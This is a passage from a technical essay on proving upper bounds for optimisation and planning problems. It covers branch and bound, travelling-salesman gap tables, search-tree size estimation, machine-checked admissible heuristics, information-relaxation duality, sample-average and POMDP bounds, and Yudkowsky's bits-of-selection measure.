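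For a target in row 4, every square is one step closer and the region weighs 1/x ≈ 1.618, so the argument no longer rules out reaching the target. Proving that row 4 is reachable requires a sequence of moves that gets there, and such sequences exist. The weights also give a lower bound on the size of the army. The 18 heaviest squares below the line weigh less than 1 in total and the 19 heaviest weigh exactly 1, so an army needs at least 19 soldiers to reach row 4. The smallest army that succeeds has 20.

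### Branch and bound

Few problems have a V as neat as Conway's. *Branch and bound* is a general procedure that combines relaxation with the kind of case split that settled the contractor's problem. The program keeps the best plan found so far and a list of subproblems, each covering some of the possible plans. It takes a subproblem from the list and solves a relaxation of it. If the resulting bound is no better than the best known plan, the program discards the subproblem. If the bound is better and the relaxed plan is also possible in the original problem, the program records it as the new best plan and is finished with that subproblem. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and puts both parts on the list.

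At any point in the search, the optimum is at most the highest bound among the remaining subproblems, or the score of the best known plan if that is higher. The program can therefore always report the gap between this upper bound and the best known plan's score, and the user can stop early and still have a valid bound. The contractor might start with the greedy plan worth 18 and the fractional bound of 21, a gap of 3. After the split on A, no plan with A beats 18 and the best plan without A is worth 19, so the gap is zero.

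The University of Waterloo puts the number of possible tours of the Korean bars at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The relaxation behind that proof lets a tour use fractions of a link between two stops. At every stop, the fractions must add up to 2 (one link in, one link out). For any group of stops, the links leaving the group must add up to at least 2, which prevents the tour from breaking into separate loops. Cutting planes then remove fractional solutions that no real tour could match.

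The University of Waterloo team's record of an earlier computation, a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, shows the best tour found getting shorter while the proven lower bound on tour length rose, narrowing the gap between them. Lengths are in metres.

| Stage | Shortest known tour | Proven minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any splitting, November 2020 | 20,253,378 | 20,251,280 | 2,098 |
| After one split | 20,253,378 | 20,251,395 | 1,983 |
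| After 34,649 subproblems, February 2021 | 20,253,378 | 20,253,019 | 359 |
| After a better tour turned up | 20,253,062 | 20,253,019 | 43 |
| After 386,025 subproblems | 20,253,062 | 20,253,062 | 0 |

William Cook, who ran the computation, was about to shut it down in February when the search produced a tour 131 metres shorter than the best one known. Keld Helsgaun merged the two tours and saved another 185 metres within hours. The final result shows that the original gap of 2,098 metres arose because the tour was 316 metres too long and the bound was 1,782 metres too low. Nobody could have known that split in November, because a gap measures only the sum of the two errors.

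The gap is also useful for tours that nobody has proved optimal. The next table combines results from several University of Waterloo pages, including *World TSP* for the cities.

| Tour | Stops | Most by which the tour can exceed the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | 0 |
| Stars, core of the HYG catalogue | 109,399 | 0 |
| Nearest stars in an early Gaia catalogue | 250,000 | 0.00043% |
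| Cities of the world | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
| Stars, second Gaia catalogue | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

The Korean tour is the largest tour using road distances that anyone has proven optimal. Some solved star tours are larger. The biggest has 119,614 stops, although the University of Waterloo team notes that it is really two separate problems. The tour of 109,399 stars took only 127.7 days of processor time, a tiny fraction of what the UK pubs tour needed. For the 250,000 stars, splitting raised the bound by only 0.9 parsecs and left a gap of 4.2 parsecs, in a tour of almost a million parsecs. For the 1.33 billion stars, the team thinks the tour is much better than the gap suggests because the bound is weak.

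In the worst case, *branch and bound* can be as slow as checking every plan. *Branch-and-Bound Solves Random Binary IPs in Polytime* (2020) partly explains why it is often faster. For random problems of the contractor's type, with a fixed number of budgets, the number of subproblems typically grows only polynomially with the number of jobs. Speed also depends heavily on the relaxation. The paper cites a result by Frieze for travelling-salesman programs in which the relaxation allows separate loops and distances can depend on direction. In some of these cases, every branch-and-bound proof needs an exponential number of subproblems.

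### Estimating how long a proof will take

Before starting on a proof, it would help to know whether the search will take an hour or a century. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the efficiency of backtrack programs*, introduced a simple way to estimate the size of a search tree without searching it. The program walks from the root to the end of one branch, choosing at random among the children of each node. If it sees n₁ children at the root, n₂ at the next node, and so on, its estimate is

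1 + n₁ + n₁n₂ + n₁n₂n₃ + …

The estimate is right on average. If the walk passes through a given node with probability p, the formula counts that node as 1/p when the walk passes through it and as 0 otherwise. Each node's average count is p × 1/p = 1, so the average estimate is the number of nodes.

The contractor's problem is a small example. Let the root be the empty plan, and let each branch add a job that fits the budget and comes later in the alphabet. The tree then has 17 nodes, one for each affordable subset. The root has five children. Suppose the walk goes to B, which has three children (B+C, B+D and B+E), then to B+D, which has one child, and ends at that child, B+D+E. The estimate is 1 + 5 + (5 × 3) + (5 × 3 × 1) = 36.

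| The walk ends at | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 3/15 | 6 |
| D+E | 3/15 | 11 |
| A+E or C+E | 3/15 | 16 |
| B+C or B+E | 2/15 | 21 |
| A+D+E or C+D+E | 3/15 | 26 |
| B+D+E | 1/15 | 36 |

The average is exactly 17, but 60% of walks underestimate the size of the tree. Lopsided trees make this much worse. For example, a tree could have 20 levels below the root, with two nodes at each level, only one of which has children. This tree has 41 nodes, but half of all walks stop at the first level and give an estimate of 3, and 15 out of 16 give 31 or less. About one walk in 500,000 reaches the bottom and gives an estimate of 2,097,151. Those rare walks keep the average correct, but a user who tries 100 walks will almost certainly not see one.

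This happens in real computations too. *NumPSLA* (2025) used the method to count geometric arrangements and found that it systematically underestimated, with a few exceptional overestimates. The paper notes the same pattern for branch-and-bound trees. One remedy is to follow up to B nodes at every level instead of one, which *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* (2025) applies to software testing. The estimate is still right on average, and on the lopsided tree B = 2 is enough to return 41 every time.

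Since the estimate is never negative and is right on average, it exceeds 100 times the true size in at most 1% of walks. So if a single walk, chosen in advance, gives an estimate of a billion, we can say with 99% confidence that the tree has at least ten million nodes. A low estimate doesn't give a similar upper bound on the tree's size, so it is weak evidence that a proof will need little computation.

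### When an almost perfect heuristic is not enough

*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) tests whether a better heuristic makes a proof of optimality manageable by giving A* a heuristic that is wrong by only a small constant, c. If the true remaining cost from a state is h*, the heuristic returns h* − c, or zero if that would be negative. Such heuristics are better than anything available for most planning problems.

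One of their test problems is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps. Even with a heuristic that is never off by more than one step, A* has to extend at least 5,046,269 states, half of all reachable states. With an error of three steps, it has to extend 10,092,510, nearly all of them, so the heuristic is no better than having no heuristic. These numbers slightly more than double with each added ball.

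The robot can carry the balls in any order, so a huge number of states lie on some optimal plan. For each of these states, the cost so far plus the true remaining cost equals 47, the length of an optimal plan. If the heuristic underestimates the remaining cost by one, the sum is 46, and A* can't rule out a 46-step plan through that state without searching further. A* therefore spends nearly all its effort ruling out plans one step shorter than the best.

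Helmert and Röger proved similar results for a lift that collects passengers and for stacking blocks. The stacking task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With a heuristic error of one step, A* has to expand at least 254 states for 8 blocks and 2,605,384 for 14. The theorems cover particular families of tasks that they constructed. Their measurements on standard competition tasks showed the same exponential growth for the lift, but a less clear trend for the blocks.

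The results apply to A* and to similar methods that rely only on expanding states and on an admissible heuristic. A planner that treats the balls as interchangeable can solve Gripper in polynomial time, because it only needs to count how many balls are in each room. Finding a plan that need not be optimal is also very fast. In 2007 a planner that did not guarantee optimal plans solved all 20 Gripper tasks in milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners solved no more than 8.

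### Who checks the bound?

An upper bound is only as good as the argument and the program behind it.

In *Mechanising Theoretical Upper Bounds in Planning*, Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish set out to verify a set of theorems by Rintanen and Gretton (2013) with HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theorems concern upper bounds on plan length. A bound of N means that if any plan reaches the goal, some plan does so in at most N steps, so a planner that has tried every plan of up to N steps can stop. Rintanen and Gretton's method splits a problem into parts and combines the bounds on the parts into a bound on the whole.

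The attempt failed because the central inequality was false. In Abdulaziz and colleagues' counterexample, getting from one state to another can take 7 steps. One part of the problem, taken by itself, seems to have a shortcut, a single action that makes three conditions true at once. In the full problem, this action also requires a fourth condition, which no action can make true. The short plan for the part therefore doesn't extend to the whole, and the combined bound is too low. A planner using that bound could wrongly report that no plan exists. Abdulaziz and colleagues changed the definition so that a shortened plan may only use actions from the plan it replaces, in the same order, and proved the corrected inequality in HOL. They presumed that Rintanen and Gretton's algorithm and experiments were sound, since these computed the bounds differently.

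Linear-programming software usually works with rounded numbers, and a small rounding error can push a bound past the true optimum even when the theorem behind it is correct. For a tour of 100 million stars, the University of Waterloo team solved the relaxation only approximately. They then adjusted the solution to satisfy all the conditions for a valid certificate, and computed the bound from it with fixed-point arithmetic to control rounding. As with the contractor's price of 1.5, an inexact price gives a looser bound but never a false one, provided that the final sum is right.

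A planner can also write out its proof for another program to check. According to Pereira and colleagues, Dold and colleagues (2025) extended A* to produce a certificate of optimality as it searches, and an independent program, VeriPB, then checks the certificate. A user who distrusts the planner needs to trust only the checker and the translation of the problem into the checker's language. However, the planner has to produce a new certificate for every task.

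### Heuristics with machine-checked proofs

Pereira and colleagues built LeanPlan, which uses a single proof to show that a heuristic is admissible for a whole family of tasks. A language model (GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiments) receives a description of the family and some training tasks. It writes a heuristic in Lean, a programming language that can also express theorems and proofs, together with a proof that the heuristic satisfies the two conditions for admissibility. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the proof, so acceptance doesn't depend on the language model's assessment of its own work. An automatic controller rejects any submission that adds new axioms or skips a step.

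One of the resulting heuristics is for a lift that can go from any floor to any other in one move. It adds up

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers on board) + (floors the lift still has to visit)

where the last term leaves out the floor the lift is on. Each waiting passenger still has to board and get off, which takes two actions, and each passenger on board has to get off. A move reaches at most one of the required floors. So no single action lowers the total by more than 1, and the total is zero once everyone has arrived. Suppose the lift is on the ground floor and two people on different upper floors want to come down. The heuristic gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes 7 actions, because the lift also has to return to the ground floor, which the heuristic didn't count.

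Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on 13 families of tasks, including three new ones that the model could not have seen in public training data. The model produced a heuristic and an accepted proof for all 13. On average, each family took 70 minutes and cost $17.30. They then compared LeanPlan with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner whose guarantees nobody has machine-checked, giving each planner 300 seconds of processor time per task.

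| Tasks | Number | Solved by LeanPlan | Solved by Scorpion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten families from a 2023 planning competition | 900 | 281 | 221 |
| Three new families | 270 | 67 | 51 |

Much of the lead comes from one family, Spanner, in which a worker walks down a one-way path and has to collect enough spanners on the way. LeanPlan solved 72 of its 90 tasks and Scorpion solved 30, probably because LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners are left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan's total for the competition families is 209 and Scorpion's is 191. Scorpion did better in four of those ten families. The language model was run only once on each family, so it isn't clear how much the heuristics would vary between runs.

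The proofs hold for tasks of any size, and the heuristics did comparatively well on large ones. Among the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their family, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13, so even LeanPlan left 542 without a proven optimum. An admissible heuristic gives a bound on every task it covers, even if the search never finishes. But the bound may be loose, since even a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible and trivial to prove so.

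Each proof also depends on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no two blocks rest directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts and does not use the heuristic if a check fails, which happened in three of the 1,170 test tasks. The checks also found an error in one of the competition's training tasks, where a floor tile was marked as empty although a robot was standing on it.

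LeanPlan handles only problems in which every action costs the same, and its proofs do not cover claims that a task has no solution. A user also has to trust Lean's kernel and compiler, the program that reads the task, and the definitions of what counts as a plan. LeanPlan's guarantees, like any bound, hold only within the planning model.

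## Proving an upper bound when outcomes are uncertain

When chance affects the outcome, a program searching for the best policy has to consider every action after every possible run of events, which is rarely feasible. The usual relaxation gives the planner information it would not really have.

### Letting the planner see the future

Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind door 1 with probability 0.6 and behind door 2 with probability 0.4. The planner opens one door and keeps what it finds. Door 1 is worth 6 on average and door 2 is worth 4, so the optimum is 6. An imaginary planner that could see the prize before choosing would win 10 every time, and this value is called the *perfect-information bound*.

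To compute this bound for a larger problem, a program samples a complete future, meaning the result of every chance event. It finds the best sequence of actions for that future, then repeats this for many futures and averages the scores. Nothing is uncertain within a single future, so each sampled problem is one with known outcomes. (If actions affect the odds, the program can draw the underlying random numbers in advance and let them determine the outcome together with the actions.)

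The average is an upper bound because the imaginary planner can ignore what it has seen and follow any real policy, so in each future it does at least as well as the best real policy.

We can add chance to the contractor's problem by supposing that the client for job B pays either 4 or 16, with equal probability, and that the contractor finds out only after choosing the jobs. B is still worth 10 on average, so B+C is still the best plan, worth 19. If the contractor knew the payment in advance, they would choose B+C when the client pays 16, for a total of 25, and A+D+E when the client pays 4, for a total of 18. The bound is the average of these totals, 21.5.

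The bound exceeds the optimum by exactly the value of perfect information, which is 2.5 for the contractor and 4 for the two doors. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, point out that the bound is weak in the many problems where perfect information is valuable. It can be almost useless. For example, if a planner has one guess at a random six-digit code and a correct guess wins 10, the optimum is 0.00001 and the bound is 10.

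### Charging for foresight

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, tighten the bound by subtracting a penalty from the imaginary planner's reward. The penalty depends on the planner's actions and on the future it has seen. A penalty z is *valid* if its average is zero or less for every real policy, which cannot see the future, but the average may be positive for policies that use foresight.

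Let r be the total reward, π any real policy, and π′ any policy that may use foresight. For every valid penalty,

E[r(π)] ≤ E[r(π) − z(π)] ≤ max over π′ of E[r(π′) − z(π′)]

The first inequality holds because π's average penalty is zero or negative, so subtracting it can't lower π's average score. The second holds because the imaginary planner can use any real policy. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the average score of every real policy, a result called *weak duality*.

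For the two doors, let the penalty be the reward the planner actually gets minus the average reward for the door it opens.

| Prize behind | Door opened | Reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty | Reward minus half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

For a planner without foresight, the average penalty is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 for opening door 1 and also 0 for opening door 2, so the penalty is valid. With the full penalty, the imaginary planner gets 6 from door 1 and 4 from door 2 wherever the prize is. It therefore always opens door 1, and the bound is 6, the true optimum. With half the penalty, it opens whichever door has the prize and gets 8 from door 1 or 7 from door 2, so the bound is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6.

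Brown and colleagues also prove *strong duality*, which means that if the optimum is finite, some valid penalty makes the bound equal to it. One such penalty is r − v*, where v* is the optimum. It is valid because no real policy earns more than v* on average, and subtracting it from r leaves the imaginary planner with v* whatever it chooses. This proves the theorem, but using this penalty in practice requires already knowing v*.

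A more practical penalty uses an estimate of how much reward the planner can still collect from each state. The penalty at each step is the estimate for the state that will actually come next, minus the average estimate over all the states that could come next. These penalties average zero for every real policy, even if the estimate is poor, so a poor estimate can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. If the estimate is exact, the bound equals the optimum.

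The certificate function V for problems with known outcomes can also serve as the estimate. With chance events, V(s) must be at least the average of reward + V(s′) for every action. V(start) is then an upper bound by itself. Brown and Haugh (2017) prove in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that, for problems of minimising cost, a penalty built from such a function gives a bound at least as good as the function does. Their problems never end and have a discount factor δ. To keep sampled futures finite, they replace discounting with a probability of 1 − δ that the problem stops at each step.

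### Inventory and stock options

Brown and colleagues tested the penalties on a firm that orders goods over ten periods and pays for storing surplus stock and for running short. Demand comes from a low, medium or high distribution, with averages of about 1, 9 and 16 units. The distribution can change between periods, and the firm sees the demand but not the distribution. Finding the best policy would mean solving about 10^12 small optimisation problems.

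Because the aim is to minimise cost, simulating a policy gives an upper bound on the lowest possible cost, and the relaxation gives a lower bound. In one setting, demand was likely to start high and then fall permanently. A simple policy based only on the current period cost about $111, and the lower bound was $92.

Brown and colleagues then compared the two planners' orders. The imaginary planner cut its order just before demand collapsed, and the penalty for doing so was too small. The estimate behind both the policy and the penalty assumed that leftover stock would always save the firm a later purchase. A better estimate, which included the cost of storing goods nobody wanted, lowered the policy's cost to $107.5 and raised the bound to $107.0. So about $15 of the original $19 gap came from a loose bound, and only about $3.5 from a poor policy.

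The new estimate made the policy worse in some other settings. But in each of the 84 settings tested, one of the two simple policies came within 2% of the optimal cost. Computing the bounds took little extra time. For one setting, simulating the original policy took 7.2 seconds and computing the bound took another 0.2 seconds.

In their other test, Brown and colleagues valued options that the owner can exercise at any time before they expire. A put option, for example, is the right to sell a share at a fixed price. The share price, its volatility (how strongly it fluctuates) and the interest rate all varied randomly. They simulated a policy that would be optimal if volatility and interest rates never changed. In the case with the largest remaining gap, a one-year right to sell a $100 share for $110 was worth about $13.42 under that policy. The upper bounds depended on what the imaginary planner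 could see.

| Seen in advance | Upper bound without penalty | Upper bound with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share price, volatility and interest rates | $22.84 | $13.68 |
| Volatility and interest rates only | $15.14 | $13.52 |

Revealing less to the imaginary planner gives a tighter bound, but makes each sampled problem harder because the share price is still uncertain. Across 18 options, the gap between the policy's value and the tightest bound was 0.2% to 0.8% of the option's value. In the case shown, the imaginary planner's choices also suggested a better rule for when to sell, which added about $0.06.

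Brown and Haugh list applications to gas storage, investment portfolios and other problems, and report that fairly simple policies are often nearly optimal. Published examples may over-represent problems where the gap between the policy's result and the bound was small. Balseiro and Brown also use penalised bounds to prove that greedy policies approach the optimum in certain large problems, including versions of the contractor's problem with chance events.

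### One plan for many sampled futures

The *sample-average bound* limits foresight differently. In *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) draw a batch of n futures and look for the single plan with the best average score over the batch. They repeat this with new batches and average the results. Restated for scores rather than costs, their theorem is that the expected result is at least the true optimum.

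The truly best plan's average score over a random batch may be too high or too low, but its expected value is the optimum. The best plan for the batch scores at least as well on that batch, so its expected score is at least the optimum. This upward bias, known as the optimizer's curse, makes the highest score unreliable as a lower bound but valid, in expectation, as an upper bound.

With n = 1, this is the perfect-information bound. As n grows, one plan has to suit more futures, and Mak and colleagues prove that the expected bound never rises. For the contractor with the unpredictable client, the expected bound falls as follows.

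| Futures per batch | Expected bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 19.81 |
| 10 | 19.36 |
| 100 | about 19.01 |

As with other relaxations, a good but suboptimal plan for each batch does not give an upper bound. With 1,000 futures per batch, choosing greedily by value per unit of cost would nearly always pick A+D+E and give 18, below the true optimum of 19. If the exact optimum for each batch can't be computed, a relaxation of each sampled problem gives a looser but still valid bound.

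Mak and colleagues tried the method on four cost-minimisation problems. For each, they tested a candidate plan with 30 batches and calculated, with about 95% confidence, the most its cost could exceed the optimum.

| Problem | Possible futures | Futures per batch | Largest likely gap, as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning vehicles | 4.5 × 10^25 | 25 | 0.2% |
| Expanding a power system | 5.6 × 10^6 | 25 | 0.08% |
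| Running a freight fleet | 1.1 × 10^12 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Expanding a telecoms network | 10^70 | 1,000 | 8% |

Such small batches were enough partly because Mak and colleagues scored the candidate and each batch's best plan on the same futures, which cancelled much of the random variation. For the freight fleet, separate samples and a slightly different candidate gave a limit of about 1% instead of 0.07%.

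All four problems have only two stages, a decision now and a response once everything is known. In longer problems, if every sampled future starts with a different observation, that observation identifies the future, and the policy has perfect information from then on. Mak and colleagues note that their result extends to more stages if the sampled futures branch at every stage. The resulting tree grows exponentially with the number of stages, as in Kearns and colleagues' sparse sampling.

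### Sampling error and looseness

A bound computed from sampled futures can be wrong by chance. The contractor's perfect-information score is 25 or 18 with equal probability, so the average could fall below 19 if the client pays 4 in most of the sampled futures. The usual remedy is to report a confidence limit. With 100 sampled futures, the standard error is 0.35. Adding 1.64 standard errors to the average gives a figure that is at least 21.5, which is above the optimum, about 95% of the time.

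More samples reduce this error but do not make the underlying bound tighter. The contractor's average converges to 21.5 rather than 19, however many single-future samples are taken. For the two doors, every sampled future gives exactly 10, so the confidence interval has zero width, but the bound is still 4 too high.

A good penalty reduces both the bound and its standard error. In the option example with everything revealed, the penalty cut the bound from $22.84 to $13.68 and the standard error from 15 cents to 2 cents. With the ideal penalty and perfect information, an optimal policy has the same penalised score in practically every future, so the estimate has no sampling error.

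Noise in the penalty itself loosens the bound. Brown and colleagues also tried penalties that they had to estimate with a further simulation inside each sampled future. An unbiased estimate keeps the bound valid on average, but the imaginary planner can see the estimation errors and choose actions whose penalties were estimated too low. For the same put option, one such method gave a bound of $17.74 with 10 inner trials and $13.58 with 1,000. More simulation does tighten the bound here, though it can take hours.

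Larger batches reduce the looseness of a sample-average bound, and more batches reduce its sampling error. The looseness can shrink slowly, as *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) shows with an example in which the planner picks a number x between −1 and 1 and scores x times a standard normal random number. Every choice is worth 0 on average, but the best choice for a batch of n futures scores about 0.8/√n. Halving the looseness therefore takes four times as many futures per batch. The contractor's bound falls faster because one plan is clearly better than the rest.

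Bayraksan and Morton also distinguish a guarantee that a plan is within 1% of the optimum from a statement that it is within 1% with 95% probability. The 95% is usually approximate, because the calculation treats the average over batches as normally distributed, which is justified only for large samples.

### Planners that see only part of the state

In many problems, the planner never learns the exact state. It has a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, which it updates after every observation. Such a problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The best policy depends on the belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

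One relaxation, called QMDP, assumes that the state becomes fully visible after the next action. It solves the fully visible problem, which gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. For a belief b, the upper bound is the highest value of Σ b(s)Q(s, a) over all actions a.

If the planner facing the two doors has to open one now, QMDP gives the exact value, 6. If the planner can first wait one step without losing any reward, the optimum is still 6, because waiting reveals nothing. But QMDP assumes that the prize would be visible afterwards, so it values waiting at 10. The bound is loose whenever the planner would need effort to find out the state, or could not find out at all. Brown and colleagues computed a similar bound for their inventory problem by revealing the demand distribution in every period. The computation took 0.08 seconds, but the bound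 was far looser than the bounds with penalties.

*Point-based solvers* maintain both an upper and a lower bound and improve them at selected beliefs. Let p be the probability that the prize is behind door 1. Opening door 1 has an expected score of 10p, and opening door 2 has an expected score of 10(1 − p). The expected score of any fixed policy is also a straight line in p, so the highest of the known lines at each belief is a lower bound there.

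The upper bound comes from mixing beliefs. A belief of 0.6 is the same as an 80% chance of having a belief of 0.5 and a 20% chance of being certain of door 1, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If someone told the planner which of the two applied, it could do no worse. The value at 0.6 is therefore at most 0.8 times the value at 0.5 plus 0.2 times the value at 1, which is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The bound depends heavily on which points the solver uses. Without the point at 0.5, it would have to mix the two certainties, each worth 10, and the bound would be 10.

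HSVI and SARSOP are two well-known solvers of this type. Both concentrate on beliefs that matter for the current problem, and SARSOP tries to stay close to those an optimal policy could reach. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) states that such methods struggle with large numbers of states because they must compute a complete belief at every point in the search.

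Planners for large POMDPs usually sample possible futures. POMCP, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, has a guarantee only as the search grows without limit, while DESPOT's guarantee holds with a certain probability. Barenboim and Indelman instead compute bounds from an unfinished search, using the exact total probability of the futures examined so far. For the upper bound, they assume that every unexamined future brings the highest possible reward, and for the lower bound, the lowest possible.

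Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 10. For one action, the search has examined futures with a combined probability of 0.9, and these contribute 5.4 to the average score. The action is then worth between 5.4 and 5.4 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. For another action, the examined futures have a combined probability of 0.8 and contribute 3.2, so it is worth between 3.2 and 5.2. The planner can discard the second action with certainty. (In a longer problem, the program also has to take the best later action at each point, using the upper bounds for one calculation and the lower bounds for the other.)

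These bounds are valid whenever the search stops and however it chose the futures, so they have no sampling error. Barenboim and Indelman also give a search rule that reaches the exact optimum in a finite number of steps. But the method needs the actual probabilities of states and observations, not just a simulator that produces samples. The bounds can also stay wide for a long time. If each of ten steps can bring any of ten equally likely observations, even a single policy has 10^10 possible observation sequences. A search that has examined a million of them can cover all the possibilities for about six steps, but the bounds must use extreme rewards for nearly all the possibilities in the last four.

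### What a sensor allows

A robot's sensors also limit how well it can do, whatever program runs on it. Majumdar and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Performance Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control and Policy Learning*, calculate such a limit from two quantities. One is the best average reward q that the robot could get without looking at its sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the *mutual information* I between the sensor reading and the state, which measures how much the reading reveals about the state. For a single decision, no policy can average more than the largest p that satisfies

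p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The proof compares the real sensor with a dummy that gives each reading as often as the real one does, but at random, regardless of the state. With the dummy, no policy can get an average reward above q. Mutual information measures how much the distribution of state-reading pairs differs between the two sensors, which limits how much a policy's average reward can differ between them.

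Suppose a sensor identifies the correct door with probability 0.8. Without it, the planner wins with probability q = 0.6. The mutual information is about 0.186, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.876, so no policy can average more than 8.76. The best policy, following the sensor, averages 8. If the sensor provided no information, the mutual information would be 0 and the bound would fall to 6.

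In one of Majumdar and Pacelli's experiments, a simulated robot had to get past six randomly placed obstacles by choosing one of ten paths. Its sensor measured distances along a set of rays, but the readings were noisy and sometimes missed an obstacle. Using samples, they found with 95% confidence that no policy with five rays could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. They then trained a neural network with 50 rays that avoided collisions about 86% of the time. A larger network or more training could not bring the five-ray robot up to that level on this task.

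The 79% figure depends on the assumed sensor errors and on the ten available paths. Majumdar and Pacelli extend the bound to several decisions by working backwards from the last one, but the calculation has to go through every possible sequence of actions. With ten actions and ten steps, there are already ten billion sequences.

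## What a random sample of plans shows about the best plan

All the upper bounds so far rely on some known structure, such as a budget that can be relaxed or a distribution of future events. Without such structure, anyone who can score plans can still score a large random sample of them. The results show how rare plans better than the best one sampled must be, but they do not limit how good those plans could be.

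### How many plans could beat the sample

Suppose someone draws N plans independently from a *reference distribution*, which gives each plan its probability of being drawn, and all of them score at most x. Let p be the share of the distribution that scores above x. Each draw misses this share with probability 1 − p, so all N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were greater than 1 − β^(1/N), the chance of missing it every time would be below β. So with confidence 1 − β,

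p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

The statement also holds if x is the best score in the sample, because that score can be below the level that a share p of the plans exceeds only if all N draws are below it.

For N = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the limit is 0.03%. At 95% confidence, it is always close to 3/N. In a space of 10^20 equally likely plans, 0.03% is 3 × 10^16 plans, and any of them could score slightly higher than x or a thousand times higher. Fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it to rarer plans gives a guess at how much higher those plans might score, but not a bound.

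Suppose the contractor draws ten times from the 17 affordable plans, with every plan equally likely on each draw. The probability that all ten draws miss B+C is (16/17)^10, or about 55%. If the best plan drawn is A+D+E, worth 18, the formula's upper bound on the share of better plans is 26%, or four of the 17, although only B+C is actually better. To have a 95% chance of drawing B+C at least once, the contractor would need 50 draws, about three times as many as checking every plan once.

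### Bits of selection

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed measuring an optimisation process by how small a target it hits. If a share p of the reference distribution scores at least as well as a given plan, that plan has log2(1/p) *bits of selection*. Each additional bit halves p, so a one-in-a-million plan has about 20 bits. If the 17 affordable plans are equally likely, A+D has 2.5 bits, A+D+E has 3.1 and B+C has 4.1.

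A share of 0.03% corresponds to 11.7 bits, so with 95% confidence, any plan that beats all 10,000 draws has at least 11.7 bits. A planner that could never select harder than 11 bits would therefore produce plans that score no higher than the best of the sample. The sample sets no limit for a planner that can select harder than that. A single best plan among 10^20 has 66 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed, and covering 30 bits takes about 3.2 billion draws.

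The essay *A universal score for optimizers* considers using the same measure to compare game-playing programs. It concludes that plain random sampling is hopeless for a good chess program because no randomly drawn strategy would ever do as well, so the sample would only give a lower bound on its score in bits. One suggested remedy is to sample mostly good strategies and correct for the bias, but this requires a player at least about as strong as the program being tested.

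### Which reference distribution?

The number of bits depends on how the random plans are drawn, and there are usually several reasonable ways to draw them. Here are three for the contractor.

| How the contractor draws a plan | Chance of drawing B+C | Bits | Chance that ten draws miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 32 subsets, with a score of zero if it exceeds the budget | 1/32 | 5.0 | 73% |
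| Any of the 17 affordable subsets | 1/17 | 4.1 | 55% |
| Adding random jobs that still fit until none does | 2/15 | 2.9 | 24% |

The last method does best because it never stops while it has enough money for another job, so it can only produce four different plans. A commenter on *A universal score for optimizers* points out the related problem that merging several similar actions into one changes the score, even though the agent has not changed.

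Long plans are a further problem because the number of bits grows even when the agent only repeats its first choice. In the essay's example, an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and scores that number. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices do at least as well, which gives 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs total 16 or more, which gives 2.7 bits. After ten rounds of 8, it has 8.5 bits.

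Another commenter suggests drawing random computer programs instead of random sequences of moves. The program "always pick 9" has the same chance of being drawn however long the game lasts, and it always beats the agent, so the agent's bits can't grow without limit. A sample of programs would also be much more likely to include simple, repetitive plans, which would almost never appear in a sample of random sequences. But the result then depends on the programming language, because the language determines which programs are short.

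Yudkowsky notes that people give a solution little credit if it seems obvious to them. In effect, they measure it against a reference distribution that already favors good solutions. The same happens when a language model supplies the random plans, because bits of optimization measured relative to its output leave out the selection that took place in training.

Other critics of Yudkowsky's proposal objected that it ignores how many attempts the optimiser needed. It also ignores the size of the scores. An agent that gets 0.9 when its options are 0, 0.9 and 1 has the same 0.6 bits as one that gets 0.1 when its options are 0, 0.1 and 1. Turning a limit on selection into a limit on the score therefore requires knowing something about how scores are distributed.

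### Planners whose selection is limited

In *best-of-n sampling*, a common way to get better answers from a language model, a program draws n plans from a reference distribution, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. We know exactly how strongly this planner selects for high scores, so we can reverse the sampling argument to bound what it does.

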